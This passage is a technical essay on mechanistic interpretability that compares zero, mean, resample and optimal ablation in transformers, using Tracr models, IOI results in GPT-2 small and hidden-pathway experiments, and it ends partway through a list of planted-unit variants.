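In a trained model, nobody knows for certain what a component contributes. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. At each position, one of their programs outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

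The compiled model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. One edge runs directly from the input to that head. The head averages over the characters up to the current one, so the only information it uses from this edge is each character's position.

The edge carries the same positions for every input. Resampling it from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x, changes the letters but not the positions, so the head works as before. Zeroing the edge removes the positions, and the head fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though the weights and the program are the same.

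This difference had already affected an evaluation of circuit-finding algorithms. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested an algorithm called ACDC on this compiled model and on another that reverses a sequence. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those whose ablation barely changes the output. The ground truth for the test was the set of edges that the model needs under zero ablation, but ACDC normally replaced activations with ones from other inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.679 on the proportion model and 0.200 on the reversing model. With zero ablation, it scored 1.000 on both.

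Miller and colleagues instead kept resampling in the algorithm and changed the ground truth to the edges that the model needs under resampling. ACDC and two other algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly. For the other two algorithms, Miller and colleagues also switched from ablating nodes to ablating edges, so ACDC gives the cleaner comparison. Its earlier results had been correct for resampling but scored low because the ground truth did not match that ablation method.

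Researchers also often use published circuits in trained models as ground truth. These circuits were mostly found by replacing activations with averages or with activations from other prompts. ACDC recovered them better with activations from other prompts than with zeros, scoring 0.869 against 0.539 for IOI and 0.853 against 0.701 for the task of giving a later year. Zeros may have done worse because the circuits were found with other replacements, or because zeros give noisier results in trained models.

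Miller and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. If it is, the zero-ablation circuit is the right one.

### Constant across which inputs?

The same decision comes up whenever all of a task's prompts have something in common. Suppose the task is to complete Python code, and some learned features are active whenever the text is Python. Mean ablation over the task's prompts leaves these features at their usual value, so the circuit doesn't need to include them. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include them, along with every other feature the model needs to write any code at all. A researcher studying how the model picks the right variable name would want to leave those features out, while one studying how it knows to write Python would want to include them.

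Mean ablation leaves the Python features out only because the average comes from Python prompts. Let $\mu_{\text{task}}$ be a component's average output on the task and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ its average over the reference distribution. Mean ablation then removes

$$a(x) - \mu_{\text{ref}} = (\mu_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}) + \delta(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from the task average. If the two averages are equal, only the deviation goes. Otherwise, the ablation also removes whatever sets the task apart from the reference distribution.

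Suppose a feature outputs 1 on Python and 0 on all other text. Its mean over Python prompts is 1, so mean ablation changes nothing on those prompts. If the mean is instead taken over web text that is 5% Python, it is 0.05, and mean ablation has almost the same effect as zero ablation.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, averaged activations over the whole pretraining distribution instead of one task's prompts. Their models were trained only on Python code, so these averages preserve what is common to Python but not what is common to a narrower task. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the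 second to copy its type.

The detecting neuron is active at the opening mark in every prompt of the task. If Gao and colleagues had computed a separate mean for each position over the task's own prompts, mean ablation would probably have left this neuron near its normal value. The circuit could then have omitted it and kept only the neuron that distinguishes the kinds of mark. The explanation would be shorter but would leave out how the model finds the mark.

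The result of mean ablation also depends on whether activations are averaged separately at each position. In the compiled model, separate averages would preserve the positional information on the disputed edge, while a single average over all positions would destroy it, making the edge part of the circuit again. This may partly explain why the two versions of mean ablation that Méloux and colleagues tried in Llama produced such different circuits.

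Some constants can be estimated from almost any ordinary text. Sun et al. and Owen et al. both computed averages on one collection of web text and tested them on other collections, including books, with almost no loss in performance.

For more varied tasks, a suitable reference distribution may be hard to find. Park and colleagues studied models that write long solutions to maths problems, where prompts differ in length and content and the same position can fall at different stages of the reasoning. In a pilot on one competition benchmark, they mean-ablated five heads that had emerged during training for reasoning and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuit. Each ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They chose zero ablation for their main experiments, partly because mean ablation distinguished the two groups so poorly.

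That is a weak reason to prefer zeros. Two groups of heads can carry equally useful information and still show different effects under zero ablation because the constant parts of their activations differ. Park and colleagues treat a large effect only as evidence that removing the heads completely harms the model.

### A missing constant or an abnormal value?

Zero ablation can also do more damage than mean ablation because later components respond erratically to a value they never received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* favours this explanation for its own results. When GPT-2 small was pruned for an acronym-completion task, mean ablation gave a model that was 33% smaller and still 100% accurate. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model was more than about 20% smaller. But zeroing could also have caused this collapse by removing constants the model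 needed, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

Li and Janson found that, for the median head or MLP on IOI, replacing the output with the best possible constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros. Any constant completely removes the output's deviation from its mean, so most of the damage from zeros must come from the value zero itself. The best constant also did only 33.0% as much damage as the mean, so even mean ablation does more than remove information. We can't tell from either figure whether zero is harmful because something useful is missing or because the value is strange.

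To find out what the constant part does, a researcher can zero the component and then return its mean to one later component at a time, or return only the part of the mean that points in a particular direction. Returning the whole mean to every later component would be the same as mean ablation. If the constant makes the model output a name, then returning only the part that raises the logits of names should restore most of the performance.

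Another test is to move the constant in small steps and leave the deviation alone, by replacing $a(x)$ with

$$a(x) - t\mu, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t = 1$ the constant is gone, but all the information that varies between inputs remains. In the 4-or-6 example, the model's output falls by $5t$, so a tenth of the shift has a tenth of the effect. This steady decline suggests that the model uses the constant in proportion to its size. If performance instead stays flat until the activation leaves its normal range and then collapses, an abnormal value is the better explanation. The test isn't decisive, because a model can also use a constant to cross a threshold, for instance to make one token receive most of a head's attention.

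To control for the size of the change, the researcher can shift the activation by a vector as long as $\mu$ but in a random direction. If random shifts do as much damage, the damage probably doesn't come from losing this particular constant. Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized values as a control and found no drop in performance. But this changes each value by only about 0.2, compared with up to about 2,500 for the massive ones, so it doesn't rule out that any change as large as zeroing the massive values would have broken the model.

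Sun and colleagues' better evidence comes from training a GPT-2 model whose attention heads each had an extra key and value, which the model could learn and use as an explicit bias. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations, which suggests that massive activations serve as a bias in the ordinary model. It is doubtful that this result generalizes, because Owen and colleagues found that explicit biases do not always work in other models. They also found that zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2 hardly changes its perplexity, so the training experiment used a kind of model that apparently doesn't need these constants once trained.

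## Removing information versus inserting wrong information

Mean ablation preserves the constant part of a component's output, but it can still do a lot of damage. This may happen because the model loses information about the current input, or because the replacement value carries its own information, which may be false. Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing.

Spoofing can make a model treat one prompt as if it were another. It can also give later layers contradictory inputs, because the replacement activation fits a different prompt while the other components still reflect the real one. Such a combination never occurred in training, so the model's output may be poor for reasons that have little to do with the component's role.

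Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without this information, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component carries one bit of information in both cases, so the larger loss doesn't mean it carries more.

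Resample ablation seems especially prone to spoofing when prompts differ in structure. Li and Janson's prompts for the task of giving a later year all follow one template, and a random prompt differs from the original only in the years and one noun. IOI prompts follow many templates, so resampling may replace an activation from "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone at the store" with one from the same position in "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on the year task and much more on IOI. Some of the damage on IOI probably comes from mismatched sentences rather than names.

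### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. If $a$ replaces component $A$'s activation, the average damage is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the original model's. They use KL divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g$.

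No other total ablation can do less damage. Let $R$ be the value that some total method writes in, whether fixed or random. Because $R$ is independent of the input, the average damage when $R$ happens to equal $r$ is just $g(r)$. The method's overall damage is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)] \ge g(a^*),$$

since an average can't be lower than the minimum. Zero and mean ablation are cases where $R$ never changes, and resample ablation is a case where it is random. The proof doesn't cover partial ablations such as activation patching, whose replacement can depend on the input.

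Every total ablation removes all of a component's information about the input. If one total method does more damage than another, lost information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ is spoofing.

They tested this on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small by ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. Starting from the mean, they used gradient descent to find a constant for each token position. They also patched in activations from prompts with different names. They consider this the best earlier measure of deletion because the two prompts share nearly all their other words.

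| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
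| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

According to Li and Janson, spoofing accounts for most of the effect that zero, mean and resample ablation measure for the median component. Optimal ablation also produced the ranking of components closest to that of counterfactual patching.

Optimal ablation and counterfactual patching agree less on the size of the damage than the median suggests. For the median component, optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as counterfactual patching, but averaged over all components, counterfactual patching did more than eight times as much damage as optimal ablation. A few components with large effects must account for most of that difference. They could be the ones that carry the names, since a counterfactual prompt supplies wrong names and a constant can at best supply none. If so, counterfactual patching also spoofs a good deal in those components,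 which makes it an imperfect standard for judging the other methods.

### Does the excess damage come from false information?

The proof shows that the excess damage doesn't come from lost information, but it doesn't show that all of it comes from false information. Zeroing can also break a model by removing a constant that the model needs. Optimal ablation does no damage in that case because it can choose the same constant. Li and Janson's account therefore counts all the damage from zeroing as spoofing, even if it comes only from the missing constant.

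Optimal ablation can also miss a component that the model normally uses. *Causal scrubbing* describes an imaginary model with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. The model normally uses the first two modules, but when the second outputs zero, it uses the third instead and performs almost as well. Zeroing the second module therefore suggests that it does nothing, while resampling it does considerable damage because the model keeps using its output, which is now wrong.

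*Causal scrubbing* uses this example to argue against zero ablation. Li and Janson argue that zeroing accurately measures deletion in a model trained with dropout, because the model has learned to treat zero as an absence of information. (They don't recommend training with dropout for this purpose, since it encourages redundancy, which makes models harder to analyze.) Optimal ablation would agree with zeroing here, because zero is one of the constants available to it. The disagreement is about what "important" means, since the model can do without the second module, but its answer on ordinary inputs depends on that module's output.

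The best constant may also be an unusual value. Li and Janson restrict the constants for attention heads to vectors that the head could write to the residual stream, but these can still be far from the head's normal outputs. They acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. IOI fits that argument poorly, since Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers in the same model.

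An unusual constant is the same on every prompt, so it can't contain the answer to a particular one. If the ablated model still picks "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on the next, the information must come from other components. The constant can still change how later layers use that information, or supply a fixed preference that suits the whole task, such as a preference for names.

A researcher could test whether the unusual value matters by restricting the search to activations that the component actually produced on other prompts. Resample ablation averages $g$ over such activations, so the best of them must do no more damage than resampling does on average:

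$$g(a^*) \;\le\; \min_{x'} g(A(x')) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}[g(A(x'))].$$

If the minimum in the middle is close to $g(a^*)$, an ordinary value is nearly as harmless as the optimized one, and the low damage doesn't depend on an abnormal activation. If the minimum is much higher, the optimized constant has an effect that no normal output has. For a fair comparison, the researcher should select both constants on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another.

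These concerns are greater when researchers ablate many components at once. Li and Janson also searched for IOI circuits, choosing the edges and replacement constants together. At 1,000 edges, the circuits they found with optimal ablation did 32% less damage than the best ones they found with counterfactual patching, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behavior than researchers had inferred from earlier methods.

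Alternatively, the constants may account for some of the circuit's performance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a related objection to zero and mean ablation, which is that a search with enough components to choose from can select ablations whose effects cancel out and so produce almost any desired result. Trainable constants give the search even more freedom. Li and Janson limit this freedom by training one constant per component instead of one per edge, but GPT-2 small still has 156 components.

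One of their results favors optimal ablation nonetheless. Under the other methods, their search found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues identified by hand and did 84–85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage than the hand-made one. Li and Janson think this suggests that the other methods had unfairly penalized a good circuit. The result could also occur because well-chosen constants help every circuit and so reduce the differences between them. Testing the optimized constants on a deliberately poor circuit would help distinguish these explanations, because the circuit should still perform badly if the constants aren't compensating for its flaws.

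### Comparing a swap with a deletion

Li and Janson want to remove the effect of wrong information, while Guo and colleagues use it as a measurement. Guo and colleagues overwrite a component's output at the last token twice, once with its output on a different prompt (the donor) and once with zeros. They pick each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in the model's logit difference and in how strongly each layer contributes to the logits.

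Let $Y$ be the original logit difference, and let $Y_{\text{swap}}$ and $Y_{\text{zero}}$ be its values after the two interventions. Guo and colleagues calculate two indices and subtract one from the other:

$$S_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\text{swap}} - S_{\text{zero}}.$$

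They interpret a positive $\delta$ as a sign that the component carries content, since inserting wrong content disrupts the model more than removing the content. If $\delta$ is negative, they conclude that the model depends mainly on the component outputting something, and less on what it outputs.

On factual recall, the first MLP in GPT-2 small had a swap index of 0.181, which was 2.31 times its zero index, for a contrast of 0.103. For example, when the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the activation from the donor prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first to 95th place among the model's predictions. This MLP ranks first on Guo and colleagues' score, but zero ablation and two other standard methods ranked it far lower. A measure of each component's direct contribution to the logits ranked it 11th, and a gradient-based estimate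 ranked it 13th.

The gap between the first MLP's first place and its ninth place under zero ablation may have little to do with swapping. In a separate check, Guo and colleagues report that it also ranks first under zero ablation when they use the squared index. The ninth place probably comes from averaging signed changes, as they do when they rank components by zero ablation in a later pruning test. In a signed average, increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. Two rankings based on the same ablation can therefore differ because the changes are summarized differently.

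The pruning test has the same problem. When Guo and colleagues kept only the two highest-ranked components and zeroed the other 22, accuracy was 70.0% with the swap ranking and 57.4% with the zero ranking. With four components the zero ranking did slightly better (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two were nearly equal. The swap ranking's advantage with two components doesn't show that swapping is the better ablation, because the rankings also differed in whether they squared the changes.

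### What a linear model would predict

A positive contrast can also arise without any special sensitivity to wrong content. Suppose that later layers are linear, so the component simply adds a number $z$ to the model's score. Let $z$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts. Replacing $z$ with its mean changes the score by $\mu - z$, whose expected square is $\sigma^2$. Replacing it with an independent draw $z'$ changes the score by

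$$z' - z = (z'-\mu) - (z-\mu).$$

This is a difference between two independent deviations, so their variances add up to $2\sigma^2$. Replacing $z$ with zero changes the score by $-z$, whose expected square is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$. The last column of the table applies these formulas to the component that outputs 4 or 6 with equal chance.

| Replacement | Expected squared change | Component that outputs 4 or 6 |
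|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| Independent random input | $2\sigma^2$ | 2 |
| Zero | $\sigma^2+\mu^2$ | 26 |

In a linear model, resampling does twice as much squared damage as mean ablation, even though the model treats every value in exactly the same way. A researcher who finds this ratio therefore doesn't need nonlinear effects to explain it.

The expected squared change also depends on the choice of donors. If the original and donor values have correlation $\rho$, it is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Donors similar to the original prompt reduce it, while donors chosen to be different increase it, up to $4\sigma^2$ when every 4 becomes a 6 and every 6 becomes a 4. Patching from an opposite prompt can therefore cause four times as much squared damage as mean ablation in a purely linear model.

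With independent donors, Guo and colleagues' contrast becomes

$$\delta = \frac{2\sigma^2 - (\sigma^2+\mu^2)}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\sigma^2-\mu^2}{2\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The sign of the contrast depends only on whether the component's variance is larger than its squared mean. For outputs of 4 and 6, the contrast is negative because the variance, 1, is less than the squared mean, 25. Subtracting 5 from the component's output and adding 5 to a bias elsewhere in the model changes neither the function the model computes nor the content the component carries. But the component now outputs −1 or +1, so the contrast is positive.

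Guo and colleagues' proof contains the same terms. They assume, among other things, that the output responds almost linearly to the component, and show that the contrast then compares the varying part of the component's output with the constant part. This is reasonable to measure, but the contrast can be positive even when wrong content does no harm beyond what its distance from the right value causes.

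They also repeated the comparison with mean ablation to check that the result didn't depend on zeros. The table shows the two components they focus on. The zero indices follow from the contrasts they report on the same pairs.

| Component | Swap | Mean | Zero | Swap minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.067 |
| Attention layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

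Guo and colleagues treat the positive contrasts in the last column as confirmation. However, in a linear model with independent donors, swap minus mean is positive for any component whose output varies, so this check could hardly have failed. A more demanding test is whether swapping does more than twice as much damage as mean ablation. The ratios are 1.65 and about 1.4, so neither component meets it.

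Matching probably explains little of this shortfall. In another run, random donors gave the first MLP a swap index of 0.202 and matched donors gave 0.181, with heavily overlapping intervals. For a component whose mean contribution is close to zero, the linear model predicts that mean and zero ablation do equal damage and that swapping does about twice as much. The MLP's results roughly fit this prediction. The mean index has a 95% interval from 0.078 to 0.132, so its difference from the zero index could be sampling error.

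The attention layer's results don't fit the linear model, in which zeroing can never do less squared damage than mean ablation. Here zeroing did about a third as much, and the interval for the mean-ablation index (0.022 to 0.033) lies well above the 0.009 for zeroing. Guo and colleagues expected smaller contrasts from mean ablation because they consider it the gentler method, but it did more damage than zeroing in both rows. Either something nonlinear happens after the attention layer, or the way later layers use its output depends on the prompt.

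Guo and colleagues provide better evidence about content with an experiment that compares swaps only with other swaps. A factual prompt has a subject, such as a person, and a relation, such as "is a citizen of" or "performs". The researchers chose donor prompts that shared the original prompt's relation, its subject or neither, with 141 pairs of each kind.

| Component | Neither shared | Same relation | Same subject |
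|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| Attention layer 9 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.014 |

Keeping the relation fixed removed 62% of the effect of swapping the first MLP's output, while keeping the subject fixed removed only 20%. For the attention layer, the subject accounted for nearly all of the effect. The factor of two is present in every column, so it can't cause these differences. This supports the claim that at the last token the first MLP's output mainly reflects the relation and the attention layer's output mainly reflects the subject. But the strength of the effect varies a lot among the 22 relations. The first MLP's swap index reached 0.93 for one and was above 0.10 for only 11.

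The linear model also helps interpret Li and Janson's results. They show that the mean is the best constant if the readout is linear, damage is measured by squared error, and the way later layers use the component doesn't depend on its output. Under these conditions, optimal ablation should do as much damage as mean ablation and half as much as resampling. KL divergence behaves much like squared error when changes are small, so the comparison is reasonable for most components.

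The actual medians were 33.0% and 17.7%. The second is about half the first, which suggests that the difference between mean ablation and resampling is close to the linear prediction for a typical component. The difference between mean ablation and the best constant does not fit the linear prediction and needs another explanation, such as later layers that respond nonlinearly or use the component differently on different prompts.

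### Average input or average effect?

Many studies report signed averages, such as the average fall in logit difference, instead of squared changes. If the later layers were linear, mean ablation and resampling over many draws would give the same signed average. Any difference that remains after enough draws must come from nonlinearity in those layers.

Let $f(a)$ be the model's score on one prompt when the component's activation is $a$ and earlier computations stay the same. Mean ablation gives $f(\mu)$. Resampling many times and averaging the scores gives $\mathbb{E}[f(a')]$. For a single number with modest variation, a second-order expansion gives

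$$\mathbb{E}[f(a')] - f(\mu) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2,$$

where the second derivative $f''$ measures curvature. If the activation is a vector, the right-hand side becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activation.

Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0, a-5)$ from the component that outputs 4 or 6. The neuron outputs 0 for a 4 and 1 for a 6, an average of 0.5. Under mean ablation, it always receives 5 and outputs 0, so the average falls by 0.5. Under resampling, it still receives 4 half the time and 6 the other half, so the average doesn't change. A researcher could conclude from mean ablation that the component raises the neuron's output, and from resampling that it has no effect.

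In this example, resampling gives the correct average effect, but the average hides the effects on individual prompts because increases and decreases cancel. The average squared change is 0.5 under both methods, so curvature has removed the factor of two that the linear model predicts. It could have done the same to Guo and colleagues' ratios. They found that holding the outputs of late layers at their original values undid 82% of the squared change from swapping the first MLP's output. Most of the effect therefore passes through later layers, where curvature could easily arise.

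*Causal scrubbing* describes how the same problem can make an unimportant component seem helpful or harmful. Suppose a model's numerical predictions are higher when one module's activation is exactly at its mean. The activation never normally takes that value, so training would not have corrected this. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the predictions are usually too high, because it increases the error, and harmful where they are usually too low, because it reduces the error. Resampling avoids both mistakes because it uses only values that the module produces.

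In the comments on Miller and colleagues' LessWrong post, a reader asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. Someone replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods replace activations, and that it pushes the model towards a particular wrong output. The reader then explained that by resampling they had meant averaging the result over all the possible replacements. In their view, mean ablation and a single random draw both approximate that average with little compute.

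Resampling with a single draw is noisy on any one prompt, but its errors average out over many prompts if the draws are independent. The error from mean ablation comes from curvature, and more prompts don't reduce it. Resampling therefore estimates the average effect better, but mean ablation may be more precise when there are few prompts and little curvature.

Mean ablation can still be the right choice. If an engineer shrinks a model by replacing a component with its mean, $f(\mu)$ describes how the smaller model will behave, and the average over random activations doesn't.

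Miller and colleagues support their concern about wrong outputs with a task in which the model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation can reduce accuracy to chance, 33%, while resampling reduces it to 0%. They explain that resampling pushes the model towards a particular different sport. However, if the three sports were equally common and the replacements came from athletes chosen independently, a third of the replacements would indicate the right sport, and accuracy would again be about 33%. A score of 0% requires replacements that nearly always indicate a wrong sport, so the difference here seems to come from how the replacements are chosen, not from curvature.

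## Activations the model never produces

Ablation methods can also disagree because one of them puts the network into an off-distribution state, an internal state that no ordinary input produces. The network's response to such a state may have little to do with how it normally works. Researchers usually raise this objection against zero ablation, but the other methods can produce such states too.

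### How each method can produce an unnatural state

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The output is close to (9, 1) when the subject of a sentence is singular and close to (1, 9) when it is plural, so the natural outputs form two clusters.

| Replacement | Value written in | Distance to the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 9.1 |
| Mean | (5, 5) | 5.7 |
| Output from a random input | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 0 |
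| One of the two numbers from an input of the other kind | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 8.0 |

A later neuron might compute $\max(0,\, 6 - a_1 - a_2)$. In both clusters $a_1 + a_2 = 10$, so this neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary input. It also outputs 0 under mean ablation, because the means sum to 10 too. Under zero ablation it outputs 6, which can change the model's answer in a way that never happens on ordinary inputs.

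Mean ablation has a different problem, which appears if two other neurons compute $\max(0,\, a_1 - 5)$ and $\max(0,\, a_2 - 5)$. On any ordinary input, one of them outputs 4 and the other outputs 0. Under mean ablation both output 0, so later layers receive neither the "singular" signal nor the "plural" signal.

Resampling always replaces a component's output with a value the model actually produces, but the model may never produce that value together with the other components' outputs, as with the mismatched IOI sentences. If a second component also encodes the subject's number, the two will encode different numbers about half the time.

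An ablated activation's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to how unnatural it is. If activations vary independently with standard deviation 1 in each of 768 dimensions, a typical activation is about 28 from the mean, and two typical activations are about 39 apart. The mean is therefore closer to typical activations than they are to each other, even though none of them resembles it.

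Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching individual coordinates must eventually produce an unnatural activation unless the set of natural activations has a special shape. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because its distance from the origin is $r\sqrt{2}$.

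For the general proof, assume that patching never leaves the natural set. For each coordinate, choose any value it takes in some natural activation. Start with an activation that has the chosen first value, patch in the second from an activation that has it, and continue through the remaining coordinates. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains every combination of values. A convex set with this property is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

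The same proof works if each coordinate is the output of a whole component. Resampling components separately will therefore eventually produce an unnatural combination, unless every combination of their natural outputs can occur. The proof doesn't show how often this happens or whether it affects the model's answer.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

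- adding the difference between two conditions' average activations;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions so that patching along them changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts.

The earth mover's distance is roughly the average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. For all three interventions, the distance between the resulting activations and natural ones was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The measurements show that unnatural activations are common, but they can't be used to rank the ablation methods because none of the three interventions is a zero, mean or resample ablation of a component.

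### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural activation doesn't necessarily matter. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

and the later computation is the same as before. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

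Their example is a small network that receives four numbers and passes them to three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. The network predicts class A if the units' total output is positive, and class B otherwise. The class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. The class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both have a total of 0.

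To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives a total of 0.5, so the network chooses A. But all of that total comes from a unit that is inactive for all four natural activations. The experiment seems to confirm a claim about how the network recognizes class A, even though the network uses other units to recognize natural examples.

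The same network shows how a mean can misrepresent the activations it summarizes. The two class A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero for this average, so the network assigns it to class B.

A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, one patched activation gives A when a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives C, whereas natural activations give C only when the context value is at least 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would conclude that the intervention worked as intended.

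Grant and colleagues stress that a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally reaches its answer, but matters much less if the claim is only that changing a certain direction is enough to control the answer.

### The dispute over subspace patching

The idea of a hidden pathway goes back to an earlier dispute about patching a single direction instead of a whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

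They illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is the third number plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches from a run on 5. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The third number keeps its old value, but the second moves away from zero because the two runs differ in the first number, which is normally irrelevant.

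Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find two directions that represent which of the two names comes first, one in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the logit difference. At 100% the model would have no preference between the names on average, and above 100% it would prefer the wrong one.

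| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Removing this part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little of the effect in the residual stream. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes the trained direction, even raised the logit difference slightly. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect.

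Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They test the copying network by removing the disconnected part, and the test rejects even the third number, which does carry the signal. Without the disconnected part of that direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. In their view, natural activations usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too.

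Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP experiment found anything. The patch made the model choose the other name on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the logit difference is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would reliably change the answer.

The calculation with the copying network is a good reason not to use the removal test as a definition of an illusion. But it doesn't explain why the whole MLP activation and one direction within it had effects of opposite sign, or why random weights worked as well. These results are still evidence against the claim that the MLP normally carries the order of the names.

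### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

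Each planted unit computes

$$\max(0,\; u \cdot z - b),$$

where $z$ is the input to an MLP after the point of intervention, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot z$ above $b$ activates it. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

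- new units that affect the output directly;
- units that drive one existing neuron;
- units that drive 64 existing neurons;
- units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

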